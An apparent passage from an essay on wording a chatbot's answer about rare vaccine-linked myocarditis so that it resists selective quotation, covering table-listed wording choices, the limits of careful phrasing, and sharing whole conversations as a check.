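| The first sentence includes "in rare cases" and the rates | Anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes the size of the risk | Argument |
| The comparison with infection and its main exception share a sentence | Supporters of vaccination cannot quote the reassuring half as a full sentence | Argument |
| The English figures have a date | Readers can see that they describe earlier strains | Argument |
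| "Most patients" becomes "Most people who develop myocarditis after a vaccine" | Nobody can take "some still show signs of heart injury" to mean some of everyone vaccinated | Argument |
| The comparison with infection now has figures | Readers can see how large the exception is | Wu and colleagues' result on detail, indirectly |
| The tone stays plain, and doubt appears only where the evidence is uncertain | General hedging makes people less likely to follow a correct answer | Wu and colleagues' result on tone |
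| The question to the user comes last | People who stop reading early still get an answer | Sabouri and colleagues' result on questions, indirectly |

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the wording changes meant to prevent misuse reduce selective quotation. The argument for them is that cutting a sentence in half takes more effort than copying a whole one, is easier for others to notice, and lets them accuse the person of misquoting. The risk of being accused might deter some people, since participants in Costello and colleagues' sharing experiment seemed reluctant to post things that could damage their reputation.

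The word "can" in the first sentence may seem redundant after "in rare cases", but it keeps the sentence from becoming more misleading if someone cuts those three opening words. Without it, the cropped version would read "the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines cause inflammation of the heart muscle", which sounds as though it happens to everyone.

The new answer is about 50 words longer than the old one, and its first sentence has grown from 17 words to 50. Some readers will give up partway through, and a person who wants something short to post has more reason to trim it. A chatbot could put "Rarely" on its own line at the top for hurried readers. That word is safer to quote than "Yes", but it leaves out who is at risk.

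The first sentence is also accurate but incomplete. A reader who sees only that sentence learns how small the risk is, but not that infection carries a risk too, and could still conclude that refusing the vaccine is safer for everyone's heart. Adding the comparison and its exceptions would make the sentence about a hundred words long, and few people would finish it. The writer has to decide which fact would do the most harm if left out. The size of the risk belongs in the first sentence because without it a reader cannot tell a danger of 8 in a million from one of 8 in a hundred.

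### What wording cannot prevent

Determined users can still delete words from the middle of a sentence, crop a screenshot or invent a quotation. They can also keep asking until they get an answer that suits them, or try another chatbot. Under OpenAI's current rules they may not need to, because users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Debaters, novelists and people testing their own opinions have honest reasons to request one-sided arguments. But the model has no way to detect whether a user will label the result as one side of a debate or post it as the chatbot's own conclusion.

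Companies can do more about selective quotation by changing how answers are shared than by changing their wording. A shared answer could link to the whole conversation, including the question, as Grok's public replies on X already do unless someone deletes them. Readers could then check whether a quotation was fair. Most probably wouldn't bother, but an opponent in the argument would have good reason to.

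Careful wording also cannot make people read accurately. If the 9.8% error rate in Wu and colleagues' experiment applied to the myocarditis answer, about 98 of every 1,000 readers would misunderstand what the chatbot had told them. Some would repeat the mistake in good faith. The rate might be lower for an answer on a subject people care about, or higher for one with this many figures and exceptions.
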